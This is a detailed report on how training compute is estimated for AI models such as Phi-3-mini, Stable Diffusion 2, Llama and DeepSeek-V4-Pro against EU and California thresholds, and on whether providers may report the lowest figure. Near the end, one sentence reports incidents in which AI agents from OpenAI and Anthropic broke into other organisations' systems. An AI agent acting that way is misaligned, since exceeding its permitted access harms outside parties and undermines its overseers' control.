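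The choice also affects companies that modify the model, since they normally become providers if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

| Original compute (FLOP) | A third of it (FLOP) | Equivalent further training |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 × 10^22, formula | 2.2 × 10^22 | 3 trillion tokens |
| 6.5 × 10^23, annex | 2.2 × 10^23 | 29 trillion tokens |
| 7.9 × 10^23, with inherited weights | 2.6 × 10^23 | 36 trillion tokens |

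Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a modifier that can't know or estimate the original model's training compute may use a fixed fallback, which for a model of this kind is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22. Few companies would train someone else's small model on trillions of tokens, so the differences in the table will rarely matter.

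### Phi-3-mini: two versions on either side

The annex gives Model A 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Both match the original Phi-3-mini, which Microsoft trained between February and April 2024. Replicate, a service that hosts models, has a copy of the original card for the variant that handles long texts. It lists 512 H100s for 7 days, or 86,016 GPU-hours. With the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumed for Models B and H, that comes to

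86,016 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.50 = 1.53 × 10^23 FLOP,

about twice the annex's figure and above the threshold.

The design-based figure is better. It implies 25% utilisation, the same as for Llama 3.1 70B. The hardware-based estimate reaches 10^23 at 33% utilisation, which is near the bottom of the range that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs, so almost any outsider who started from the GPU-hours would wrongly put the model above the threshold. Counting attention adds only 11%, for a total of 8.4 × 10^22, if the model is about 3,000 wide and trained mostly on 4,000-token sequences. The hardware-based estimate at 50% utilisation would be acceptable to report only if the true compute were at least 1.07 × 10^23.

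Microsoft replaced this version in June 2024. The current card, *Phi 3 mini 4k Instruct*, covers the short-context variant. It lists the same 3.8 billion parameters, but 4.9 trillion training tokens and 10 days of training on 512 H100s.

| | Original | June 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 3.3 trillion | 4.9 trillion |
| H100-hours | 86,016 | 122,880 |
| From the design (FLOP) | 7.5 × 10^22 | 1.12 × 10^23 |
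| From the hours at 50% (FLOP) | 1.53 × 10^23 | 2.19 × 10^23 |
| Implied utilisation | 25% | 26% |

The newer version is above the threshold by both methods. If the Commission had used the current card for its example, its estimate for Model A would have been above 10^23 instead of below it.

How Microsoft produced the new version is less clear. The release notes describe an update with additional *post-training* data, which wouldn't normally add 1.6 trillion tokens. The 10 days seem to cover all 4.9 trillion, because both versions would then have processed about 11,000 tokens per second per chip. Microsoft may have retrained the model from the beginning, or the card may give combined totals for the old and new training. Either way, the total is 1.12 × 10^23. It would be higher, at 1.87 × 10^23, only if Microsoft started from the old weights and trained on a further 4.9 trillion tokens.

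Phi-3-mini's training data also included synthetic "textbook-like" text. The narrower definition excludes the compute used to generate it. With that compute included, the original version would cross the threshold if a model with 100 billion active parameters had generated about 124 billion tokens, less than 4% of the training data. Microsoft's model card gives neither the amount of synthetic text nor the model that generated it.

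### Stable Diffusion 2: when the short formula doesn't apply

Model B is an image generator that took 200,000 GPU-hours to train on 40 GB A100s, the generation before the H100. A Chinese copy of the Stable Diffusion 2 model card (Rombach, Esser and Ha, *Stable Diffusion v2-base 模型卡片*) lists the same hours and chip. The entry is under a heading about version 1, but the heading is probably a leftover, because *Wuerstchen* (2023), in its comparison of image models, lists 150,000 hours for version 1.4 and 200,000 for version 2.1.

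The annex assumes a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation:

200,000 × 3,600 × 300 × 10^12 × 0.50 = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP.

The estimate falls below the threshold if utilisation is under 46%. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (Iyengar, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the A100's actual peak of 312 trillion operations per second, which lowers the cutoff to 45%. At 40% utilisation, the estimate would be about 9 × 10^22.

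The short formula can't check this figure, because an image model of this type doesn't process tokens one at a time. During training, the software adds random noise to an image, and the model learns to predict the noise so that it can later be removed. Most of the work happens in a network called a U-Net, which slides small filters over a compressed version of the image and uses the same parameters at every position. For a 512-pixel image, the compressed version has 64 × 64 positions. One typical layer has 3 × 3 filters with 320 inputs and 320 outputs, so it takes

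2 × (64 × 64) × (3 × 3) × 320 × 320 ≈ 7.5 × 10^9 FLOP

for a forward pass, although it has fewer than a million parameters.

The Commission's general formula still works: passes multiplied by operations per pass. Iyengar and colleagues list the U-Net's layers and a formula for each kind. Adding them up gives roughly 8 × 10^11 FLOP for a forward pass on a 512-pixel image and 2 × 10^11 for a 256-pixel one. The backward pass again costs twice as much as the forward pass. The training schedule in the model's card comes to about 1.13 billion images at the smaller size and 1.74 billion at the larger, so the base model took

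3 × (1.13 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^11 + 1.74 × 10^9 × 8 × 10^11) ≈ 5 × 10^21 FLOP.

That is less than a twentieth of the annex's figure. Training for version 2.1 had processed 3.9 billion images in total. If the additional billion were all 768 pixels wide, at about 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per forward pass, total compute would rise to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

These sums are approximate, but a separate measurement supports them. *How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)*, by Patel, Yuen and colleagues, estimates from measured speeds that the base model's schedule takes 21,000 A100-hours with their software. At the chip's peak speed, that allows at most 2.4 × 10^22 operations. The estimate leaves out two frozen networks that convert images and captions into numbers before the U-Net processes them. A copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms puts that conversion at 3,784 A100-hours. Repeating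 it for each of the seven passes over the data would add at most 3.0 × 10^22 operations, also at peak speed. The total is at most 5.3 × 10^22, so the base model can't have needed 10^23 operations.

The annex's estimate is too high because it assumes 50% utilisation, while the implied utilisation is about 2% for the base model and 5% for version 2.1. Slow software partly explains this. Patel and colleagues made their own first version 2.7 times as fast, mainly by using faster attention code, converting the images and captions only once, and using 16-bit numbers in more places. Even their first version would have needed only about 57,000 hours. The rest of Stability AI's 200,000 hours may include later versions, restarts or experiments, but the card gives no breakdown.

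### Whether the examples still support 10^23

The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the short formula, such a model needs almost 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, about twice as many as Llama 3.2 1B was trained on.

With the design-based figures for Models B and H, five of the eight examples exceed the threshold instead of seven (the seven include Model B at its original 1.08 × 10^23). The median falls only slightly, from about 1.6 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^23, because the other six are language models whose compute the Commission had already calculated from parameters and tokens. The threshold of 10^23 is still reasonable as a round number.

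The examples are less useful as a guide to the hardware-based method. The Commission used that method twice, assuming 50% utilisation each time, but the implied utilisation was 5% or less in both cases. A small developer that copied the calculation with its own GPU-hours could easily take on duties that its model's actual compute doesn't require.

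## How wide the band is across the models and what causes it

For most of these models, changing the counting method changes a well-informed developer's total by 20% or less. In the table, "lowest" and "highest" are the lowest and highest totals that a developer with complete records could reach for the training run itself. The next figure also includes optional work, such as recomputed activations, and other work that counts or might count, such as fine-tuning or a teacher model's passes.

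| Model | Lowest (FLOP) | Highest (FLOP) | Ratio | With other work (FLOP) | Implied utilisation | Nearest threshold | Does the method decide the side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.79 × 10^25 | 4.07 × 10^25 | 1.07 | 4.2 × 10^25 | 35% | 10^26 | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.67 × 10^24 | 1.07 × 10^25 | 1.11 | about 1.2 × 10^25 | unknown | 10^25 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 1.14 | 7.3 × 10^24 | 25% | 10^25 | No |
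| Apertus 70B | 6.35 × 10^24 | 6.74 × 10^24 | 1.06 | no figures | 26% to 30% | 10^25 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.29 × 10^24 | 3.95 × 10^24 | 1.20 | 4.05 × 10^24 | 33% | 10^25 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.24 × 10^24 | no fuller count | – | up to 8.6 × 10^24 | 26% | 10^25 | No |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.6 × 10^22 | 8.9 × 10^22 | 1.34 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 5% | 10^23 | No, but scope does |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 7.5 × 10^22 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 1.11 | unknown | 25% | 10^23 | No, but scope might |
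| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.1 × 10^22 | no second count | – | no figures | 5% | 10^23 | No |

Some of the "other work" figures are uncertain. The V4-Pro figure assumes that post-training added 10%, which is only illustrative, and the Maverick figure assumes separate teacher passes on half the tokens. The Llama 3.2 1B figure is the sum of the model's own training (8.9 × 10^22), the training of the larger model it probably came from (7.2 × 10^23), and all the teacher passes it shares with Llama 3.2 3B (1.2 × 10^23).

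V4-Pro is the only model for which the counting method alone determines which side of the legal threshold it falls on. Its ratio of 1.11 is unremarkable, but its training compute is very close to the threshold.

### Four causes of different sizes

Outsiders' estimates vary much more than the table suggests, because outsiders also have to guess the utilisation and the number format.

| Cause | Effect on the total | Does it remain for a provider with full logs? |
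|---|---|---|
| Detail of the formula | 6% to 20% for most models, about a third for Llama 3.2 1B | Yes |
| Assuming 50% utilisation | a factor of 1.4 to 2.0 for most models, about 10 for Llama 3.2 1B and Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Only in forecasts |
| Pairing a 16-bit utilisation with the 8-bit peak | a factor of 2 | No |
| Scope | about 1% to 4% for some models, up to a factor of 3.8 for Maverick and 14 for Llama 3.2 1B | Yes, while the rules are unsettled |

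The causes of the gaps between estimates multiply. For DeepSeek-V3, the 8-bit estimate at 50% utilisation is three times the short formula's result, with a factor of 1.20 from work that the formula leaves out, 1.26 from assuming too high a utilisation and 2 from the number format. For Llama 3.1 70B, the hardware-based estimate at 50% is 1.98 times the short formula's result, with a factor of 1.14 from the attention computation that the formula leaves out and 1.74 from the assumed utilisation. Because the formula omits some work, comparing against it makes guessed utilisations look slightly less accurate than they are.

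Attention's share of the compute varies so much between designs that a developer can't know in advance whether the short formula will be within a few per cent of the fuller count. Once the design is known, the fuller count takes an afternoon.

Full logs remove the guesswork about utilisation only if someone has counted the operations correctly. Epoch AI tried several profilers (software that counts a program's operations as it runs), but none met its needs for training because they overcounted or undercounted operations and ignored some altogether. Erben and colleagues also note that drivers, compilers and the chips' instruction sets all affect how many operations the hardware performs, so both methods give approximations that warrant a margin of error.

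Scope, meaning which computation counts toward a model, barely matters when a developer trains from scratch on mostly human-written text. But it can outweigh all the other causes when a developer prunes a larger model, trains a new one on its outputs or uses it to generate training data. Better measurement can't narrow this part of the spread, because two developers can agree on every operation the chips performed and still disagree about which ones to count.

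### Why earlier comparisons found closer agreement

Erben and colleagues found an average 1.4-fold difference (standard deviation 0.68) across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information to apply both methods. A regression of one set of estimates on the other had an R² of 0.897, so one set accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other.

That R² is less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends on how widely the models vary in compute. If a sample were spread evenly from 10^20 to 10^25 FLOP and the two methods typically disagreed by a factor of two, R² on a logarithmic scale would still be about 0.96. A high value shows that both methods can tell a small model from a huge one, but it is little evidence that they would put the same model on the same side of a threshold.

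The average of 1.4 is more useful, and the estimates for the models here match it. The next table shows the hardware-based estimate at three assumed utilisations, always using the 16-bit peak, divided by the short formula's result. The short formula doesn't apply to Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the divisor there is the layer-by-layer count.

| Model | 30% assumed | 40% assumed | 50% assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
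| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 1.16 | 1.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.91 | 1.21 | 1.51 |
| Apertus 70B, 6 million hours | 1.01 | 1.34 | 1.68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.13 | 1.51 | 1.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.19 | 1.58 | 1.98 |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 1.22 | 1.63 | 2.04 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Assuming 40% utilisation, the estimates for the first six models differ by a factor of 1.41 on average, compared with 1.13 at 30% and 1.76 at 50%. The 40% result matches the study's 1.4 partly by luck, since six models are a small sample and several were included because they are near a threshold. Still, it suggests that guessing a utilisation in the middle of the usual range leads to an average difference of about this size.

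Epoch AI's 2022 comparison fits this pattern. It covered only "a few models" for which both calculations were feasible, and the estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Epoch AI recommended assuming hardware utilization of 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. It knew that a team from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft had reached 43% to 52%, but that team was trying to maximize speed. Published figures for finished models included 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 39% for Google's GShard.

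For the models here, 30% would have been a much better default than the European Commission's 50%. Compared with the short formula, all six estimates fall within the Commission's error margin at 30%, and none does at 50%. With the fuller counts, V3 falls just outside the margin at 30%, while V3 and Llama 3.1 405B fall within it at 50%. The lower default probably fits better because published GPU-hours often include lost time.

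### Why Llama 3.2 1B is an outlier

Llama 3.2 1B can't be one of the 23 models if the study measured differences as simple ratios. In any set of 23 numbers, the largest can be at most about 4.7 standard deviations above the average, so no ratio in the sample can exceed

1.4 + 4.7 × 0.68 ≈ 4.6.

The two estimates for Llama 3.2 1B differ by a factor of 6 even at an assumed utilisation of 30%. Adding this model and Stable Diffusion 2.1 to the six models above would raise the average difference at 40% utilisation from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 3.0.

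Small size doesn't explain this, since Phi-3-mini is also small and its implied utilisation is an ordinary 25%. The hardware-based method assumes that the listed hours were spent running the model at a normal speed. But many of the hours listed for Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta pruned from a larger model, seem to have gone into something else. A guess at utilisation can't correct for that, because the error is in the number of hours.

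Slow software is at least part of the reason for Stable Diffusion 2.1's low implied utilisation. Epoch AI cites an estimate that utilisation can be around 10% when a developer "doesn't optimize hard", which is still twice the implied figure.

Both earlier comparisons therefore cover models whose training hours and design come from the same project. Fewer models will fit that description as companies release more small models derived from large ones.

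Erben and colleagues conclude that the remaining disagreement is tolerable. Each of the two estimates is within a factor of 1.18 of their geometric mean. They round that up to 20% and suggest that developers need not track smaller activities in detail if these together take less than 20% of training compute. They argue that thresholds work on a scale of powers of ten, so the difference between 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP would not matter much.

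This is true for their example, which is above 10^25 either way, but not for models near a threshold. If models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across a tenfold range centred on the threshold, a 1.4-fold disagreement puts the two estimates on opposite sides of it for about 15% of them, and a twofold disagreement does so for about 30%. An allowance of 20% is also several times the 3% gap between V4-Pro's short-formula total and the European threshold.

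### How many models are close enough for it to matter

Published compute totals allow a rough estimate of how many models are between 0.7 and 1.3 times a European threshold. In that range, acceptable reports of the same model's compute can fall above or below the threshold.

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, compared with the 201 confirmed and 126 possible ones above 10^23. If these counts are from about the same time, the number of models above a given level falls by a factor of √(201 ÷ 33) ≈ 2.5 for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the number of models between 0.7 and 1.3 times a threshold is about a quarter of the number above it. Including the 126 possible models makes the decline steeper and raises that share to about a third.

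| Threshold (FLOP) | Models above it | Estimated number between 0.7 and 1.3 times it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 201 to 327 | 50 to 100 |
| 10^25 | 33 | 8 to 10 |

These estimates come from a smooth curve rather than a count of database entries, and they are probably too low for December 2026. An earlier Epoch AI count found 81 models above 10^23 and 86 possible ones, so the confirmed number more than doubled by July 2025. The database is also incomplete. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the charts show only models for which Epoch AI has an estimate, and the estimates depend on what developers disclose. Forecasts also vary widely. Erben and colleagues' projections for the number of models above 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

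Even a complete list could not show which models are really in the range. Epoch AI grades each entry by how far off it might be, and each grade's error range is meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the grade determines the probability that a model recorded exactly at a threshold has a true value between 0.7 and 1.3 times that threshold.

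| Grade | Possible error in either direction | Chance that the true amount is in the range |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 | 36% |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | 17% |
| Speculative | a factor of 31 | 12% |

Epoch AI's grades somewhat overstate the error for models like the ones here. It gives its top grade both to models whose developers published every input and to models for which it had to guess a utilisation between 30% and 50%. The true error for the first group may be only a few per cent. Epoch's database also keeps fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so anyone comparing an entry with the 10^25 or 10^26 threshold has to add it.

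Developers of the largest closed models usually keep the inputs to these estimates secret. When Epoch AI lacks them, it can fit a curve of benchmark scores against training compute for models with known totals, then read off the compute that matches another model's scores. It tries to use models trained with similar efficiency. If a developer has found a more efficient way to train, this method will overestimate the model's compute by an amount that outsiders can't determine.

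### Claude and the 10^26 threshold

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, has said that outsiders overestimate the compute used to train them. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). These include some that "pushed the frontier of capabilities", and some used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and acknowledged that Anthropic would lose some competitive advantage by publishing the information.

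The statement is a bound, with neither a total for any model nor a counting method. Anthropic had made a similar disclosure before. In March 2025 it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, as recorded by Willison (2025). A price at least permits a crude estimate. If $30 million paid for H100s at an assumed $2.50 per hour and they ran at 40% utilisation, the total would be

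12 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The 2026 statement doesn't allow even that, because "most" doesn't identify which models are below the threshold, and "below" could mean anything from 10^25 or less to 9.9 × 10^25.

According to backslashN (2026), in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, so it covers the activities that California's law names. It is unclear whether the figure also includes recomputed activations, the generation of synthetic data or a teacher model's passes, or how Anthropic counts a version that continues from an earlier one. If Anthropic counts only the additional training, two models could each be below 10^26 while their cumulative total is above it.

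A guess from the same thread shows how much these gaps could matter. The commenter Vladimir_Nesov had put the original training of Anthropic's Opus 4.x models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 8-bit training on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. After McCandlish's statement, he cut this to half as many chips running at the slower 16-bit speed, which makes a quarter of the compute, or 7.5 × 10^25. His revised guess at the design, 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens for each, gives nearly the same answer:

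6 × (450 × 10^9) × (60 × 450 × 10^9) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

If that guess were right, a fuller count that added 20%, as for DeepSeek-V3, would bring the total to 8.7 × 10^25. If Anthropic had also recomputed every activation and California's law counted that work, the total would be 1.17 × 10^26. The model could then be below the 10^26 threshold in Anthropic's statement but above it under a literal reading of the law. With both additions, the total would stay below 10^26 only if the short formula gave less than about 6.3 × 10^25. Even then, synthetic data or a teacher model could change the answer.

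Anthropic's legal position doesn't depend much on where most of its models fall, because one model above 10^26, even a planned one, is enough to make it a frontier developer in California.

On the same day, Kaplan (2026) published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which charts how well Anthropic's models predict text after pre-training, before any reinforcement learning. Such a chart can't fill the gap either, because converting prediction error into a count of training operations requires knowing how efficiently the developer trains, and McCandlish says outsiders have misjudged that efficiency.

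McCandlish's statement also bears on where the threshold should be. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, because capable models can fall below the higher figure. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because they expected the lower figure to capture too many models for regulators to examine. Either change would alter which developers have to worry about the counting method. A 10% difference would no longer matter for V4-Pro if the EU raised its threshold, but it would matter in California as well as in Europe if the threshold for large developers were lowered.

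## Whether a provider may report the lowest figure

Pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the short formula and 1.03 to 1.07 × 10^25 by a fuller count. If DeepSeek has made both calculations and believes the fuller one, may it still rely on the lower figure and treat the model as below the European threshold?

A provider may arguably report the lowest figure, because the European Commission lets providers use any method and accepts an error of up to 30%. By this reasoning, DeepSeek may use the short formula, since its result is well within 30% of the fuller count. DeepSeek could also report an even lower figure. If the true amount is 1.05 × 10^25, any figure down to 8.1 × 10^24 is within the margin.

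The argument probably fails, because an estimate can be accurate enough to report and still be on the wrong side of the threshold. But parts of the argument are stronger than they look, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on it.

### Best judgement and the written record

A figure that the provider believes is too low can still be accurate "in the providers' best judgement", as the rules require. The provider has to judge that its figure is within 30% of the truth, but it does not have to consider the figure the most likely one. A company that believes the true figure is 1.05 × 10^25 can sincerely say that 9.7 × 10^24 is within 30% of it.

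A better objection to reporting the lowest figure is that the Commission allows a margin of error because precise estimates can be difficult, for example before training is complete. A provider that has finished training and already has a better number no longer faces that difficulty. EU courts usually consider a rule's purpose as well as its wording, so they would probably not let a provider use the margin to report a number it doesn't believe.

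Providers are also supposed to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. An honest record for V4-Pro would list the prediction module, attention and the optimiser as omissions and estimate them at 6% to 10% of the total, which would show that the model was probably above the threshold. If the European Commission requested the record under *Article 91* and DeepSeek sent one that didn't disclose these omissions, DeepSeek would risk a fine for supplying incomplete or misleading information.

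Erben and colleagues point out that the AI Act normally requires providers to document a model's training compute, training time and energy consumption. But providers of open models can be exempt from this duty, so a low estimate could remove their legal obligation to keep the record that would show it was low. The Commission could still ask for the calculation, because it may request any information it needs to assess compliance.

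### An estimate does not change what the provider knows

The 10^25 threshold is in the Act, and the 30% margin is only in the guidelines. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when the computation used *is* greater than 10^25. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets that condition or "it becomes known that it will be met" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). On this reading, a company that believes its model took 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP can't avoid notifying by reporting a smaller number, because the margin determines how accurate a reported figure has to be, not whether the model crossed the threshold.

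The Commission's instructions mostly support this reading. A provider whose estimate before training is below the threshold must still monitor its actual compute in case the model crosses it later. The provider may also have to notify early if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold, and crossing is more than reasonably likely if every fuller count is above 10^25.

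The first step in those instructions does depend on the "estimated value", which favours DeepSeek, and a provider could say that it had followed them. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so it would find it awkward to fine a company for using a method it had approved. It can fine only intentional or negligent infringements, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Court of Justice could still decide that the margin has no basis in the Act. A provider that had relied on the margin in good faith would then have been above the threshold all along, but perhaps not at fault.

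The answer is less clear if a provider never makes the fuller count. The provider could then honestly believe the short formula's result, and could add that Erben and colleagues recommend that formula in most situations. This would be a good defence for a model at half the threshold. For a model at 97% of the threshold, it looks much more like negligence, because the compute the formula probably leaves out is more than the remaining 3%. No authority has said how close to the threshold a provider must be before it has to make the fuller count.

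A low figure is easier to defend when it depends on an unsettled rule about scope. DeepSeek can know how many operations it took to train its specialist models without knowing whether those operations count under the law. If it leaves them out and explains why, it has taken a legal position that may turn out to be wrong, but it hasn't misstated a fact. The same is true of the separate teacher passes for Llama 4 Maverick. Leaving out the prediction module is harder to defend, because its operations clearly count.

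California's law has no margin, so a provider can't use the argument about the margin there. The provider could still take a favourable position on scope.

### What a provider gains and risks

A provider below the threshold does not have to send the Commission any figure, so "reporting the lowest figure" usually means not notifying. A provider that does notify gives its compute to two significant figures, so a model at 1.03 × 10^25 would appear as 1.0 × 10^25, which looks equal to the threshold.

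If the model is above the threshold, the provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover if that turnover is above €500 million. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, demand measures to reduce risks, and have the model recalled from the market.

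Staying below 10^25 doesn't guarantee that a provider avoids these duties. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users. The date on which the duties begin depends on the route:

| Situation | When the duties begin |
|---|---|
| The provider notifies the Commission | When the model meets the threshold |
| The provider should have notified but did not | When the model met the threshold, so the provider is already in breach |
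| The Commission designates a model for its capabilities or impact | When the Commission informs the provider |

A provider that wrongly relies on a low figure can be fined both for failing to notify and for neglecting its duties in the meantime. It is therefore worse off than a provider whose model really was below the threshold and was later designated.

The honest alternative is to notify the Commission and argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission will consider benchmark scores, other evidence of capability, and how far the compute exceeds the threshold, which should help a provider whose model is only 3% above it. It will not accept the argument that the provider has already reduced the risks. The duties apply while the Commission decides. If it agrees that the model does not match the most advanced ones, the duties end when it informs the provider.

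A low figure mainly shifts the burden of proof from the provider to the Commission. The provider of a model above the threshold must show that it is not among the most advanced, while the Commission must show that a model below the threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact. For a company like DeepSeek, which already has an outside assessment that rates its model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best models, notifying the Commission and contesting the classification looks safer than relying on the short formula.

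### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports that the office now expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties.

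None of the published accounts mentions a question about training compute. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the topics were cybersecurity, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor the use of their models. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that she gave much the same list of safety topics in October. It links requests to OpenAI and Anthropic with incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

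These accounts only outline the requests, which may have included a question about compute. But the office seems to have started with urgent security problems at companies whose models are plainly among the most advanced, where a 10% difference in compute would hardly matter. A dispute about the counting method is more likely to begin with a company that did not notify. The office already had to decide which providers had models with systemic risk in order to ask them the extra questions for that group.

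The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which could matter more here than any formula. If the legal question is whether a provider believed the figure it reported, an engineer who saw the internal calculation can answer it.

### Proposals for narrowing the choice

The Frontier Model Forum would keep the choice of method and let it depend on context. This is sensible for models far from a threshold, such as Llama 3.1 405B.

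In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that context-dependent methods and exemptions for recomputed activations and discarded branches invite gaming by developers near a threshold. They would count all the compute a developer uses in producing the final system, whether or not the operations were theoretically necessary. Developers could still use estimates, but would have to produce an itemised report that others could audit, with a calculation and a justification for each activity.

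The concern about recomputation seems minor for the models whose figures are public. Counting it would add roughly 3% to DeepSeek-V3's compute estimate. However, the exemption gives providers an incentive to classify too much compute as recomputation, for example V4-Pro's extra routing passes.

Casper and colleagues' concern about distillation matters much more. They say the Commission's draft guidelines counted teacher models, whereas the final version exempts the training of a parent model. Counting all the training of Maverick's teacher, Behemoth, would put Maverick far above the European threshold. Their own example, DeepSeek-V3, is weaker. They say its widely quoted $6 million budget omitted large costs because V3 learned partly from R1, whose training the budget didn't include, but that training took only about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3's own.

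Casper and colleagues also address the gap left by the EU exemption for synthetic data that a developer publishes. They would generally exempt open resources too, but suggest that regulators might still count those that the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before the project began.

One of their exemptions could cause new disputes, because it would let developers leave out work that only reduces risks to society, to avoid discouraging it. Erben and colleagues advise against this because training meant to make a model safer can also make it more capable. An auditor could check the compute calculation for such work much more easily than whether the work was done only to reduce risks.

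### Averaging two estimates

Under the rule that Erben and colleagues recommend, a provider would report the harmonic mean of its two estimates, *a* and *b*:

2 × *a* × *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

The table applies this to three models, using a hardware-based estimate that assumes 50% utilisation (and, for DeepSeek-V3, the 8-bit peak).

| Model | From the design (FLOP) | From GPU-hours (FLOP) | Harmonic mean (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) |
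|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.29 × 10^24 | 9.93 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.6 × 10^22 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 10^23 |

For Llama 3.1 70B, the rule corrects a mistake, because the hardware-based estimate alone is above the threshold and the mean is below it. For DeepSeek-V3, the rule replaces a figure just under the threshold with one about half the threshold. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rule creates a mistake, because the model's own training took less than 10^23 FLOP even with attention included.

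The harmonic mean is always less than twice the lower estimate. This limits the effect of a hardware-based figure that is much too high, which is the usual error when someone guesses the utilisation, but it does little to correct a figure that is too low. Suppose a provider trained mainly on very long texts, so that the short formula misses half of the operations and gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The correct figure, calculated from its logs, is 1.2 × 10^25. The harmonic mean is 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold even though the correct figure is above it. An ordinary average would give 9 × 10^24, which is also too low but closer.

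The rule also leaves unclear whether V4-Pro exceeds the threshold. If DeepSeek's logs matched the low end of the fuller count, 1.03 × 10^25, averaging that figure with the short formula's result would give 9.99 × 10^24. If they matched the high end, 1.07 × 10^25, the average would be 1.02 × 10^25. When two estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold, it would be better to require the provider to find out why they differ.

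### The tenfold test

Erben and colleagues also suggest that a regulator compare the two estimates and treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the provider has not complied. They acknowledge that the comparison can't detect fraud, because the provider supplies the inputs to both estimates.

Checking for a tenfold gap between estimates is a poor test near a threshold. A provider could report 8 × 10^24 for a model that used 4 × 10^25 according to its logs, and the test would miss it because the gap is only a factor of five. The test can also flag companies that have done nothing wrong. The two estimates for Llama 3.2 1B differ by a factor of 9.9 at 50% utilisation and 10.1 at 51%. For the base version of Stable Diffusion 2, the factor is about 20. A regulator should treat a tenfold gap as a sign that some GPU-hours need an explanation.

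Erben and colleagues also suggest other checks. A regulator could work out the GPU-hours from the energy that training consumed, but would still need to know the utilisation. Cloud companies could confirm how many chips a customer used and for how long. Their confirmation is harder to falsify, but about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers own their machines.

None of these comparisons determines which activities count. For Maverick, the short formula gives 2.24 × 10^24 FLOP and the GPU-hours at 50% utilisation give 4.24 × 10^24, for a harmonic mean of 2.9 × 10^24. If Meta ran separate teacher passes on half of the tokens, on machines whose hours it listed elsewhere, both estimates omit the same 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. They would still omit it if better measurement made them agree exactly. An itemised report would show the Commission that the teacher passes took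 place, but the Commission would still have to decide whether they count.
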